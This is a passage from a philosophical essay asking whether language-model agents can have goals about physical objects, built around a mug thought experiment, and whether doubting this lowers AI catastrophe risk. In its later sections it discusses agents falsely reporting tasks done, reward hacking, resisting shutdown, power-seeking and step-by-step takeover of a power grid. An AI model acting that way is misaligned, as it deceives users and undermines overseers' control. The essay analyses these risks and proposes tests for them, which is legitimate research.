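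Lemelin draws a stronger conclusion, that things aren't available to language models at all. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Matthew Boyle. On an additive view, people have the same abilities as a machine plus something extra, such as a sense of self. On a transformative view, which Lemelin defends, caring changes every ability it is involved in, so a person's reading and a model's text processing are different abilities even when they produce the same answers. Boyle drew the distinction to argue that reason makes human perception different in kind from animal perception. But even if he is right, a woman and her dog can see the same bone. Two abilities can differ in kind and still be directed at the same thing, so the transformative view doesn't establish that only people can have goals about mugs.

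Shakeri complains that AI systems without care cannot challenge "their own goals", which makes sense only if they have goals.

### Cantwell Smith on answering to the object

Brian Cantwell Smith was trained in computer science and wrote philosophy about it. His book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is about the difference between a thing and a representation of it, so it bears more directly on the mug. Keer (2022) quotes its main passages in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*.

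Smith distinguished reckoning from judgment. A reckoning system processes representations that people can interpret as being about the world, but it can't itself check them against the world. A system capable of judgment takes objects to be objects and knows the difference between how things appear and how they are. It also defers to objects by changing its representations when they don't match the objects.

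Smith's example is a computer that is told to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before it does, a trickster swaps the stick for another, and the file ends up on the trickster's stick. A person could be fooled this way too, but Smith's complaint was that the computer has no means of understanding the two cases as different. It can't distinguish a particular stick from whatever fits the description "what is in the drive". The visitor who swaps the woman's mug for its double plays the same trick.

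Smith was right about a program that copies files. But if someone tells a language-model agent about the switch, it can work out that the file is on the wrong stick, that a stranger may be able to read it, and that the right stick still needs a copy. The agent therefore has some means of representing the difference, though it might not act on it. Smith's book came out before such agents existed. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, an abstract published by the University of Copenhagen, he wrote that nothing in AI "as currently conceived" approached what judgment requires, and AI has changed a great deal since.

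Smith used "registering" to mean perceiving and conceptualizing the world. According to *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, he thought symbolic AI had ignored this achievement by assuming that its symbols were already connected to things. In a symbolic program, MUG-1 stands for the mug because a programmer decided it would. A language-model agent with a camera has to find the mug in the image for itself, which at least makes it a better candidate for registering the mug.

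But Smith also associated judgment with commitment to one's own existence, wisdom and even virtue. Keer found it hard to tell when he was sketching a specific mechanism and when he was leaving room for a future theory. David Chapman, who built Pengi with Phil Agre, commented on her review without having read the book. He guessed that the book's key point was that nobody clearly understands what caring about the world would involve, and that AI systems entirely lack such care. He agreed with both claims. But if nobody clearly understands what caring is, it is hard to be sure that AI systems lack it.

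Deference is easier to check, because we can see whether an agent corrects its description when the object turns out not to match it. It also doesn't seem to require much concern for the object. A bored auditor who counts the boxes in a warehouse and corrects the ledger defers to the boxes without caring about them. A defender could reply that the auditor cares about her job. She probably does, but that isn't what makes her tally about those boxes.

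Someone can also have a goal about an object while acting only on an image of it. In the story, Khoja mistakes a reflection for the moon, but he wants to rescue the moon itself, and he is satisfied when he sees it in the sky. The story would lose its point if he only wanted to remove a bright patch from the water.

### When the coping has to happen, and whose it has to be

Suppose Haugeland and Smith are wrong about caring, but a goal about a mug still depends on practical skill. The agent might need to be coping while it pursues the goal, to have coped in the past, or only to use the words of people who cope.

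An agent doesn't need to be handling mugs while it pursues a goal about one. The woman can phone from work and ask the robot to put her mug on the shelf, and a man paralysed in an accident can want his own mug on a shelf too. Dreyfus would point out that both are still coping with something, such as a phone or a conversation, but being at ease with a phone doesn't help explain why a goal is about a mug.

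Requiring past coping is more plausible, since the woman and the paralysed man have both drunk from mugs. But it can't require having used one's hands, because someone who has never been able to move her arms can still want a particular mug after watching people use it and drinking from it with help. The requirement would have to be a history of engagement in a broad sense, and we need some reason to think that such a history matters.

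Teleosemantic theories hold that what an internal state represents depends on what the process that produced it selected for. For example, toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving things. On these theories, the state represents such things because toads with it caught more flies. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a language model is also a selection process, because it keeps the settings that reduce the model's errors. Mutations are random, whereas training adjusts the settings toward fewer errors, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters.

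If they are right, what a machine can represent depends on what its training rewarded. Training a model to predict text rewards it for keeping track of mugs only where this helps it predict words, while training a robot to lift mugs rewards it for keeping track of them directly. In the interview, Haugeland said that improving a skill makes sense only because attempts can succeed or fail in the world. A robot's attempt succeeds or fails each time its gripper closes on a mug or on air. So requiring a history may count against a model that has only processed text, but would count much less against a robot that has practised.

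People also have goals about things they have never encountered. A child who has only heard of okapis can want to see one. Her word "okapi" refers to okapis because she got it indirectly from people who had encountered them. Similarly, the philosopher Hilary Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech but still meant elms by "elm", because other people could tell them apart. If a community's skills are enough, a language-model agent has what it needs to have a goal about a mug, since the people whose words it uses handle mugs every day. Smith also thought that representation depends on "a vast network of social practices".

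However, an agent can use a community's words about a thing without having a goal about it. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a proposal by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen that a model's words can refer to things if the model is part of a linguistic community. They note that this wouldn't establish that the model has beliefs or desires. They compare it to someone who reads French sentences aloud without knowing French. The sentences may have a meaning, but the reader isn't thinking it. Similarly, a shopping list can refer to milk, but the list has no desires. The community's use of words can determine which mug the agent's words refer to, but the agent itself has to do something that makes shelving this mug its goal.

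Defenders of the goal claim can say that the child wants to see an okapi and the agent doesn't want anything. They may be right, but their argument then depends on what it takes to want something, and no longer on coping. Dreyfus's descriptions of skilled action are of limited help in explaining what wanting requires.

### Explicit goals and interrupted coping

Those descriptions also raise a problem for the goal claim. On Dreyfus's account, the woman has no represented goal while she is absorbed in making tea, and she doesn't experience the mug as an object. She forms an explicit goal about it when something goes wrong, for instance when she reaches for it and it isn't there. Then she thinks of the white mug her brother made and wonders where she left it. A language-model agent always works roughly this way, from an instruction and a description of the scene. So if absorbed coping includes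 no goals about objects, the agent's lack of absorbed coping can't directly explain why it would have no such goals.

The mug's double makes the difficulty worse. While the woman is absorbed in drinking her tea, an identical mug would serve her just as well, because she is responding to the mug as something to drink from. In this she is like Pengi, whose representations stood for roles and not for particular objects. To want her brother's mug rather than its double, she has to think of it as one particular thing with a past. Thinking of it that way is detached thought, which language-model agents are designed to produce.

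Someone who agrees with Searle that absorbed action also has goals can avoid this difficulty, but must give up Dreyfus's account of coping.

Dreyfus would reply that detached thought depends on coping and on the familiarity that comes with it. As the woman looks for the mug, she doesn't have to work out how to walk round the table, or that mugs end up in sinks more often than in ovens. Without any such familiarity, Dreyfus might say, the word "mug" would mean nothing to her.

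This describes people well, but he did not establish that it must be true of every thinker. He called showing in detail how representation derives from coping "exactly the Heideggerian project", so he regarded it as work still to be done. Also, an ability that depends on another in people may not depend on it in other systems. Children usually learn to add by counting objects, but a calculator adds without having counted anything.

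A Heideggerian would answer that the calculator's numerals are about numbers only because people read them that way, and that an agent's words are about mugs only in the same derivative sense. But the kitchen agent can reach for a mug and find that it isn't there, whereas the calculator gets no such correction from the world. Agents also have some of the familiarity the woman relies on. They learn from text that mugs end up in sinks, even if they are much worse than she is at getting round the table. So the Heideggerian still has to explain what coping contributes to a goal about an object, beyond useful knowledge and correction by the world.

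### Representations and dispositions to act

Many philosophers explain goals without mentioning coping. Goldstein and Levinstein write that nearly every theory of belief and desire combines internal representations with dispositions to act. They quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By this definition, the kitchen agent wants the mug on the shelf if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to get the mug there if its beliefs about the kitchen were true.

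Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. One of their main examples is a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out the position from the model's internal activity. The probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. When the researchers edited the internal activity to correspond to a different position, the model's choice of moves changed to fit that position, so the model was using this information.

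An Othello board that exists only as a list of moves isn't a physical object. Research on Llama 2, a model trained on text, is closer to the physical case because it found internal activity that encodes where real cities and landmarks are. Goldstein and Levinstein also report less favourable results. For example, some researchers think the Othello model relies partly on thousands of narrow rules, and tests found that models' knowledge of city maps was incoherent. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions to some degree.

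Causal theories of representation explain how a representation can be of one mug and not its double, which knowing where cities are doesn't explain. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, a photograph of an identical twin represents her and not her sister because she was the one in front of the camera, though it resembles both equally. The kitchen agent is connected to the woman's own mug through her instruction, which came from her dealings with that mug, and through the agent's first camera image, which came from light the mug reflected. The agent can therefore represent that mug without being able to tell it from the double, which partly answers Smith's objection that a computer has only a description.

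Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that language models have the dispositions that desires require, and think the evidence is inconclusive. They point out that agents get their goals from users. But a removal man also gets his instructions from a customer, and his goal is still about her piano. Whether the goal is really his own is a separate question from what it is about. They also point out that an agent usually starts each session without memories. This would be a problem for a lifelong ambition, but hardly for a ten-minute errand, since even a man with severe amnesia can want a cup of tea.

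They think instability may be the most serious problem. Small changes in the wording of a request can change what a model does. If an agent shelved the mug after one polite request but not after another with the same meaning, we would have less reason to think that it wanted the mug on the shelf. They offer two replies. The first is that each session may produce a separate agent with its own goals, so that an agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in a poem requested in another session. The second is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may underlie the changes in behavior.

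An underlying goal would help to show that models have goals, but it makes a goal about the mug less secure. An agent that wanted to please the woman might still form a subordinate goal about her mug, but it would have reason to drop that goal once it found an easier way to please her, such as telling her that the mug was on the shelf.

Stalnaker's definition can also seem too generous, since a thermostat tends to bring a room to 20 °C and would therefore count as having a goal. If someone holds a lighted match under its sensor, the heating goes off and the room gets cold. We could describe the thermostat as mistaken about the room or as successful with its sensor, and nothing else it does would favour either description. Agents can do much more than a thermostat, so we can learn more about their goals from their behaviour.

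### Four changes to the mug

Suppose the woman asks the agent to put her brother's mug on the shelf, and someone moves it from the table to the windowsill while the arm is reaching for it. If the agent is merely replaying a stored movement, the gripper closes on nothing, but if it turns towards the windowsill, it is responding to where the mug is now. A missile following a hot engine responds in a similar way, though, and an agent steering towards a white patch in the camera image would also turn to the windowsill. Smith thought this kind of direct causal contact was not enough for a relation to an object.

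Suppose someone hides the mug in a cupboard. The agent no longer has a white patch to follow, so if it starts opening cupboards, it must be relying on some representation of a mug it can't see. If it takes another white mug from the draining board, it was probably looking for anything that matched that representation. A successful search is better evidence of a goal about the physical mug than following a moving mug is, but it doesn't rule out every goal about images, because an agent that wanted a future image of a white mug on a shelf would also need to find a mug.

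If the visitor swaps the mug for its double and the agent doesn't notice, we learn nothing, because the woman wouldn't have noticed either. The test becomes informative if, after the agent has recorded a success, someone tells it that the mugs were swapped and the right one is by the sink. Correcting the mistake won't change how the shelf looks, so an agent that wanted only the image has no reason to act. If the agent goes back for the right mug, that is good evidence that its goal wasn't just about the image. It might still be trying to please the woman, so the tester should repeat the test when the agent has every reason to think she will never find out.

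A defender of the goal claim could say that the agent's goal is only about whatever fits the description "the mug her brother made". We could test this by making the description false. Suppose the agent learns that her brother bought the mug in a shop and only pretended to have made it. An agent that cared only about the description should report that there is no such mug. An agent with a goal about the mug should still put it on the shelf, because it is the one she meant. In conversation, language models can often work out what someone means despite such mistakes, since people often make them. It would be more convincing if an agent did this while controlling a robot arm.

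In the last change, the program that moves the arm falsely reports that the mug is on the shelf, while the camera shows it on the table. An agent that defers to the object will look again and try again. If the agent accepts the report, its goal may have been only to get that report, or it may have trusted a source that is usually right, as the woman does when she believes the robot. The tester can find out which is true by giving the agent stronger reasons to doubt the report and seeing whether it checks.

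We could also have the agent write the report itself, with no one checking. If it leaves the mug on the table and deliberately writes that the job is done, it has some goal that the false report serves better than moving the mug would. But it can tell this lie only if it distinguishes the mug being on the shelf from a report that the mug is there. So the lie would show that the agent didn't have the goal we gave it, but not that it couldn't have goals about mugs. The case against its having such goals would be stronger if it treated the report and the fact as the same thing in every situation, because it would then be in the position of Smith's computer with the USB stick.

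Each success could be explained more simply by a goal about something other than the mug, such as a white patch, a future image, a description or the woman's approval. But these explanations make different predictions, and none of them fits every case. If an agent passed all these tests in many kitchens and with many wordings of the request, a goal about the mug would be the best explanation of its behaviour. Reliable success across different wordings would also largely answer Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about instability.

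A defender could still deny that the mug matters to the agent, or that the agent has anything at stake. Lemelin leaves room for this by accepting that a model's answers may be indistinguishable from a person's while denying that the model understands anything. No result of the mug test could refute such a view, but we can't use it to predict where the mug will end up.

Defenders would also have to explain why a dog that ignores an identical bone and goes back for its own has a goal about that bone, if an agent that does the same with a mug has no goal about the mug. They could point to the dog's hunger, but that only explains why it wants a bone, since an identical one would satisfy it equally well. The dog's search is connected to this particular bone because the dog has come across it before, and the agent has come across the mug before too.

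## Whether the argument lowers the risk of catastrophe

An agent that can't have a goal about a mug presumably can't have one about a power station or an army either. Some writers conclude that we needn't fear AI systems taking control of such things. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger 2023) gives the fullest argument of this kind. Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher in Vienna, cites Dreyfus but starts from living cells rather than from skilled people.

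### From living cells to confined algorithms

A cell makes its own parts, a process biologists call autopoiesis. Its metabolism produces proteins and fats, including those that make up its membrane. By controlling what passes through the membrane, the cell keeps its internal chemistry within the narrow limits that proteins need to fold into working shapes. A cell has to keep making itself to survive, so Jaeger argues that every organism has at least one goal that nobody gave it, to stay alive. In his view, even a bacterium swimming towards food is pursuing its own goal, although it doesn't think. A program gets its goals from the people who write, train or instruct it, and they can delete it and reload it later without affecting how well it runs.

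Jaeger next turns to bodies and argues that a program, unlike a cell, doesn't build the machine it runs on. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one computer can run many programs. A cell has no such separation, because its DNA holds the code for the enzymes that read the DNA. A program can affect the physical world only by influencing its users or by moving robot parts that someone else has connected to it.

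He then uses the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, every problem has a defined starting point, a defined target and a finite set of possible routes between them. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, so an organism first has to work out what its problem is. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this, because defining the set of possible routes requires knowing what is relevant, which is a further problem with its own set of routes. This is close to Dreyfus's regress of contexts. Dreyfus thought computers faced the relevance problem and failed to solve it, but Jaeger thinks that for an algorithm "the problem of relevance simply does not exist", because its world consists of its code, its data and its computer, all of them explicitly defined.

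He concludes that an uncontrolled, autonomous artificial general intelligence is "an extremely unlikely scenario". He would rather people worry about deceptive uses of existing AI.

Even if AI can't set its own goals, that lowers the risk of catastrophe less than it seems to. Jaeger counts the ability to set one's own goals as part of general intelligence, so a program that pursues only the goals it was given can't qualify, whatever else it can do. But such a program could still be dangerous, just as a mercenary can be dangerous while pursuing the goals of whoever pays him. People can also give a machine a goal they didn't intend. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system that learned to play a boat-racing video game. Its designers rewarded it for scoring points, and it learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of winning the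 race.

Something can do enormous harm without making itself. A virus, for example, relies on the cells it infects to make its parts, so it isn't an agent by Jaeger's standard. Viruses don't plan, so this example doesn't show that a program could carry out a hostile plan. But to rule that out, Jaeger needs the step about small worlds.

### An agent on the internet

Suppose a small firm asks an AI agent to rent a storage unit. One listing uses photographs copied from another site. The owner of a second unit answers emails promptly but avoids the question about damp. A third looks ideal, but the council has posted a notice on its website that the road outside will be closed until March, and nobody has told the agent about it. The information is scarce, ambiguous and partly dishonest, which is how Jaeger describes information in a large world.

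He could reply that everything reaching the agent is text in a fixed format, so every possible input is well defined. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for example, there are exactly 10<sup>1000</sup> possible emails of 200 tokens. But specifying every possible email doesn't define what counts as an honest landlord. A war is likewise still a large world for a general who commands by telegraph and receives only dots, dashes and pauses.

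"Small world" could mean that a system's inputs come in a fixed format, or that the problems those inputs concern are already defined. The agent's inputs do come in a fixed format, but Jaeger's argument requires the problems to be already defined, and they aren't. He also writes that nothing in an algorithm's world is hidden from it, but the agent can't see the damp or read the landlord's mind, and it won't know about the roadworks unless it looks.

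Jaeger, Riedl and three colleagues have since defended the same step in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). They argue that algorithms can't solve the relevance problem because "they never even encounter it". In their view, things are relevant only to something that wants something, and real motivation comes from being fragile and mortal. They add that algorithms can solve only problems already encoded in their rules, "explicitly or implicitly".

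The word "implicitly" makes this claim hard to test. No programmer encoded the problem of the evasive landlord, but a model's training text describes many evasive people. If that counts as implicit encoding, so does whatever explains any other success, and no performance could count against the claim. A bacterium's attraction to sugar would also be encoded in advance, by evolution. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that organisms can go beyond what evolution gave them. Organisms probably can, but we would then need a way to tell whether a machine has gone beyond its training, and Jaeger and colleagues can't assume that it never does.

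Jaeger also discusses agents that act on the internet in *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*, a conversation with the podcaster Matthew Sheffield. He grants that a model interacting with people and other programs "is not traditional computation", but says it still carries out instructions one by one, under rules set from outside. His example is the agent program OpenClaw, whose users write the agent's personality into a "soul file". He is right that a person has to write the file. But the instructions the agent carries out one by one are about numbers, not about the people it deals with, such as landlords. The agent can still do things the file's author never thought of, just as an employee can do things the writer of their job description never thought of.

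In the same conversation, Jaeger says AI won't try to take over the world, because "there is no will, there is no motivation". He fears instead that people will hand their own decisions to machines that can't take responsibility for them. This puts him closer to his opponents than he seems to think, since Bales and colleagues list the same thing among the ways AI systems could gain dangerous power, giving the example of armies letting AI control their drones. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, also deny that language models have bodies in the biological or sensorimotor sense, yet they argue that these models change human agency more deeply than earlier tools did. So a machine could greatly influence what people do even if it is not an agent.

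### Rao and the robot body

Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, thinks it makes as much sense to fear a hostile superintelligence as to fear ghosts. He accepts that drones can kill people and that trading programs can lose billions, but regards these as ordinary engineering risks. In his view, words like "intelligence" and "intention" apply only to something with a point of view, meaning that there is something it is like to be it. A child acquires a point of view by growing up in a world where some things are near and others far, and what she sees changes predictably as she moves. This order lets her learn to tell herself apart from everything else. Rao argues that data from the internet has no such order. It "isn't about anything" in the way an infant's visual field is about the world, so a model trained on it could at best have something like a dream.

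Rao, writing about GPT-3, underestimated what a model can learn from text. He thought training on text could convey nothing about space or distance, but Llama 2, which was trained on text, encodes the locations of real cities.

Rao's argument has a larger gap near the end, where he considers training an AI in a robot body and calls this "much more promising". If he is right that AI needs a body, people can give it one. A reader on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the dangers of AI, made this point in a comment that someone copied beneath Rao's essay. The commenter asked whether Rao thought that nobody would ever build such an AI, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it couldn't. The commenter doubted all three, saying that "never" is a very long time, that nobody has solved the problem of giving AI the right goals, and that an AI could eventually copy itself and think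 like a brilliant person but a hundred times faster.

The reply about time is the strongest, since several companies already train AI in robot bodies. The other two replies need arguments that have nothing to do with bodies. In the essay, Rao says the chance of such an AI becoming a special danger is about the same as the chance of discovering that ghosts are real, but he gives no reason for so low an estimate. If dangerous AI does need a body, that could usefully delay the danger, but it wouldn't remove it.

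Jaeger can't be answered in quite this way, because he thinks an agent needs a body that makes itself, and a robot running ordinary software doesn't have one. But he told Sheffield that a real artificial agent is possible, that it would probably come out of a biology laboratory, and that "it's going to be a disaster". So his argument changes where the danger would probably come from, but doesn't remove it either.

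### Competence or meaning

The claim that nothing is relevant to a machine could mean that the machine can't tell what matters, or that it can tell but nothing matters to it. People who find these arguments reassuring have to choose between these meanings.

If machines can't tell what matters, they will fail at long plans. Suppose an AI system set out to take control of a national power grid. It would have to notice an engineer's suspicious question, an unexpected security check, a change in the staff rota and many other things nobody had told it to look for. If the plan had 50 steps and the system got each one right 95% of the time, the plan would succeed about 8% of the time. So even a modest weakness in judging relevance would make people much safer.

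But the protection shrinks quickly as machines improve. At 99% per step, the same plan would succeed about 61% of the time. Software is also easy to copy. Even at 95% per step, 30 independent attempts would give about a 91% chance that at least one succeeded. This calculation overstates the danger in that copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes and a failed attempt would alert people, but it also leaves out that an agent can often correct a mistake and carry on, which makes the danger greater.

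Some predictions of this reading have already failed. Jaeger wrote that algorithms "cannot compete with us" where a task demands common sense or involves ill-defined problems and misleading information. Agents still do poorly at some work of this kind, but one caught Anna's tax deadline, and their results keep improving. Anyone who relies on this reading has to keep checking the latest test results, because the weakness may not be permanent.

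On the other reading, test results can't refute the argument, but the argument doesn't predict what an agent will do with a mug or a power grid. Two systems could control the same electricity substation and send the same commands to the same switches, even if only one system's commands were about the switches in whatever sense the defender requires. If either system cut the power, the same hospital would lose electricity.

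A system without goals about physical things could still have a reason to interfere with a substation, because physical things are useful for almost any goal. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI system that wants only to prove mathematical theorems. Theorems aren't physical objects, but the system could use money to pay for computers to search for proofs. Those computers need electricity, and somebody can turn them off. Similarly, if an agent's goal concerned only a camera image and it taped a photograph over the lens to get the right image, it would do better if nobody could take the photograph down.

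An agent with a web browser and a means of payment can rent computers, so a defender of Dreyfus's argument can't insist both that renting computers requires a goal about them and that the agent can't have such a goal. If the agent can rent computers without a real goal about them, it might also seize computers, or keep people away from the off switch, without one.

### Dreyfus in a footnote

Philosophers who think AI could cause a catastrophe usually rely on an argument about power, which Bales and colleagues call the Problem of Power-Seeking. Resources, influence and not being shut down are useful for many different goals, so a capable system that pursues some goal may seek them. If it gets enough of them, it may come into conflict with people. Bales and colleagues say explicitly that the systems don't have to be conscious or have "humanlike beliefs and desires"; they only have to be very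 good at things that help in gaining power.

They mention Dreyfus once, in a footnote to a passage about companies that aim to build human-level AI. They acknowledge that optimism about this aim may surprise readers who know his arguments, but reply that machine learning has "moved beyond many of the paradigms" he criticized. This is correct, and it fairly answers anyone who cites his objections to symbolic AI as a reason to expect today's systems to fail.

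The answer is also very short, and "many" leaves open which of Dreyfus's criticisms still apply. The footnote cites only the 1965 report and the 1972 book, so it doesn't cover his later doubts about neural networks without bodies, which are much closer to today's systems. Those doubts have been poor predictions about competence, a point the footnote omits.

The footnote also deals only with how capable AI might become, not whether it would have goals. Elsewhere in the paper, Bales and colleagues say the assumption that AI systems will have goals "may deserve further scrutiny". They report Joe Carlsmith's view that pursuing goals is so useful for complex tasks that developers will build systems that do it, or training will produce them unintentionally. They also report Eric Drexler's view that people can and should build advanced AI without such goals. Neither view settles whether a system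 that has a goal, but to which nothing matters, would keep pursuing it when that became difficult, a question that Dreyfus's work suggests.

### Whether an unconcerned agent would give up

Someone who badly wants something may work towards it for years. She finds ways around obstacles and isn't satisfied until she actually has it. If this persistence depends on caring, an agent that doesn't care might drop its goal when someone rewords an instruction, another request comes in, or a log file incorrectly shows that the job is done. Taking power from people who resist would probably require months of steady effort, so an agent that gave up this easily would be much less dangerous.

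This is the best answer a defender can give, because it allows the lack of concern to affect what an agent does. Small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour, which is some evidence for this answer.

However, systems that care about nothing can also be too persistent. The boat kept circling to collect points. Bales and colleagues describe another system, which learned to collect virtual apples, avoid monsters and pick up shields for protection. When researchers moved it to a place without monsters, it still collected shields. A person would probably have become bored or seen that the shields were useless. So a lack of concern might make an agent give up too soon or carry on too long, and a defender of the argument who accepts either as confirmation isn't predicting anything. To draw conclusions about risk from the argument, the defender needs to say beforehand when agents will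 give up.

An agent also doesn't have to persist entirely on its own. The program that runs it can repeat the instruction at every turn and start a new copy whenever one stops. A bank can guard its vault for fifty years with watchmen who don't care about the money and each leave after a few months. If a person who wanted to do harm gave the agent its goal, that person's concern could keep the arrangement going.

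An agent that easily drops its goals isn't reliably safe either, because it may drop an instruction not to hurt anyone as easily as it drops a harmful goal.

Researchers could test the argument by giving agents a simulated job that lasts for weeks, such as running a warehouse. The agents should already be able to do each step reliably, since otherwise a failure might only show a lack of skill. Researchers could then block the usual way of doing something, send unrelated requests, or offer an easy way to record a delivery that never arrived, and see whether the agents return to the job. If agents kept abandoning it, even after more training on long jobs, this would be evidence that caring contributes something to persistence that training can't replace. If the training made them persist, the earlier failures would look like inexperience, and nobody could rely on such failures to prevent a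 catastrophe.

The warehouse job has the advantage of being harmless. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so an agent that abandons a simulated plan to seize a power grid may do so because of its training rather than because it lacks the concern to continue.
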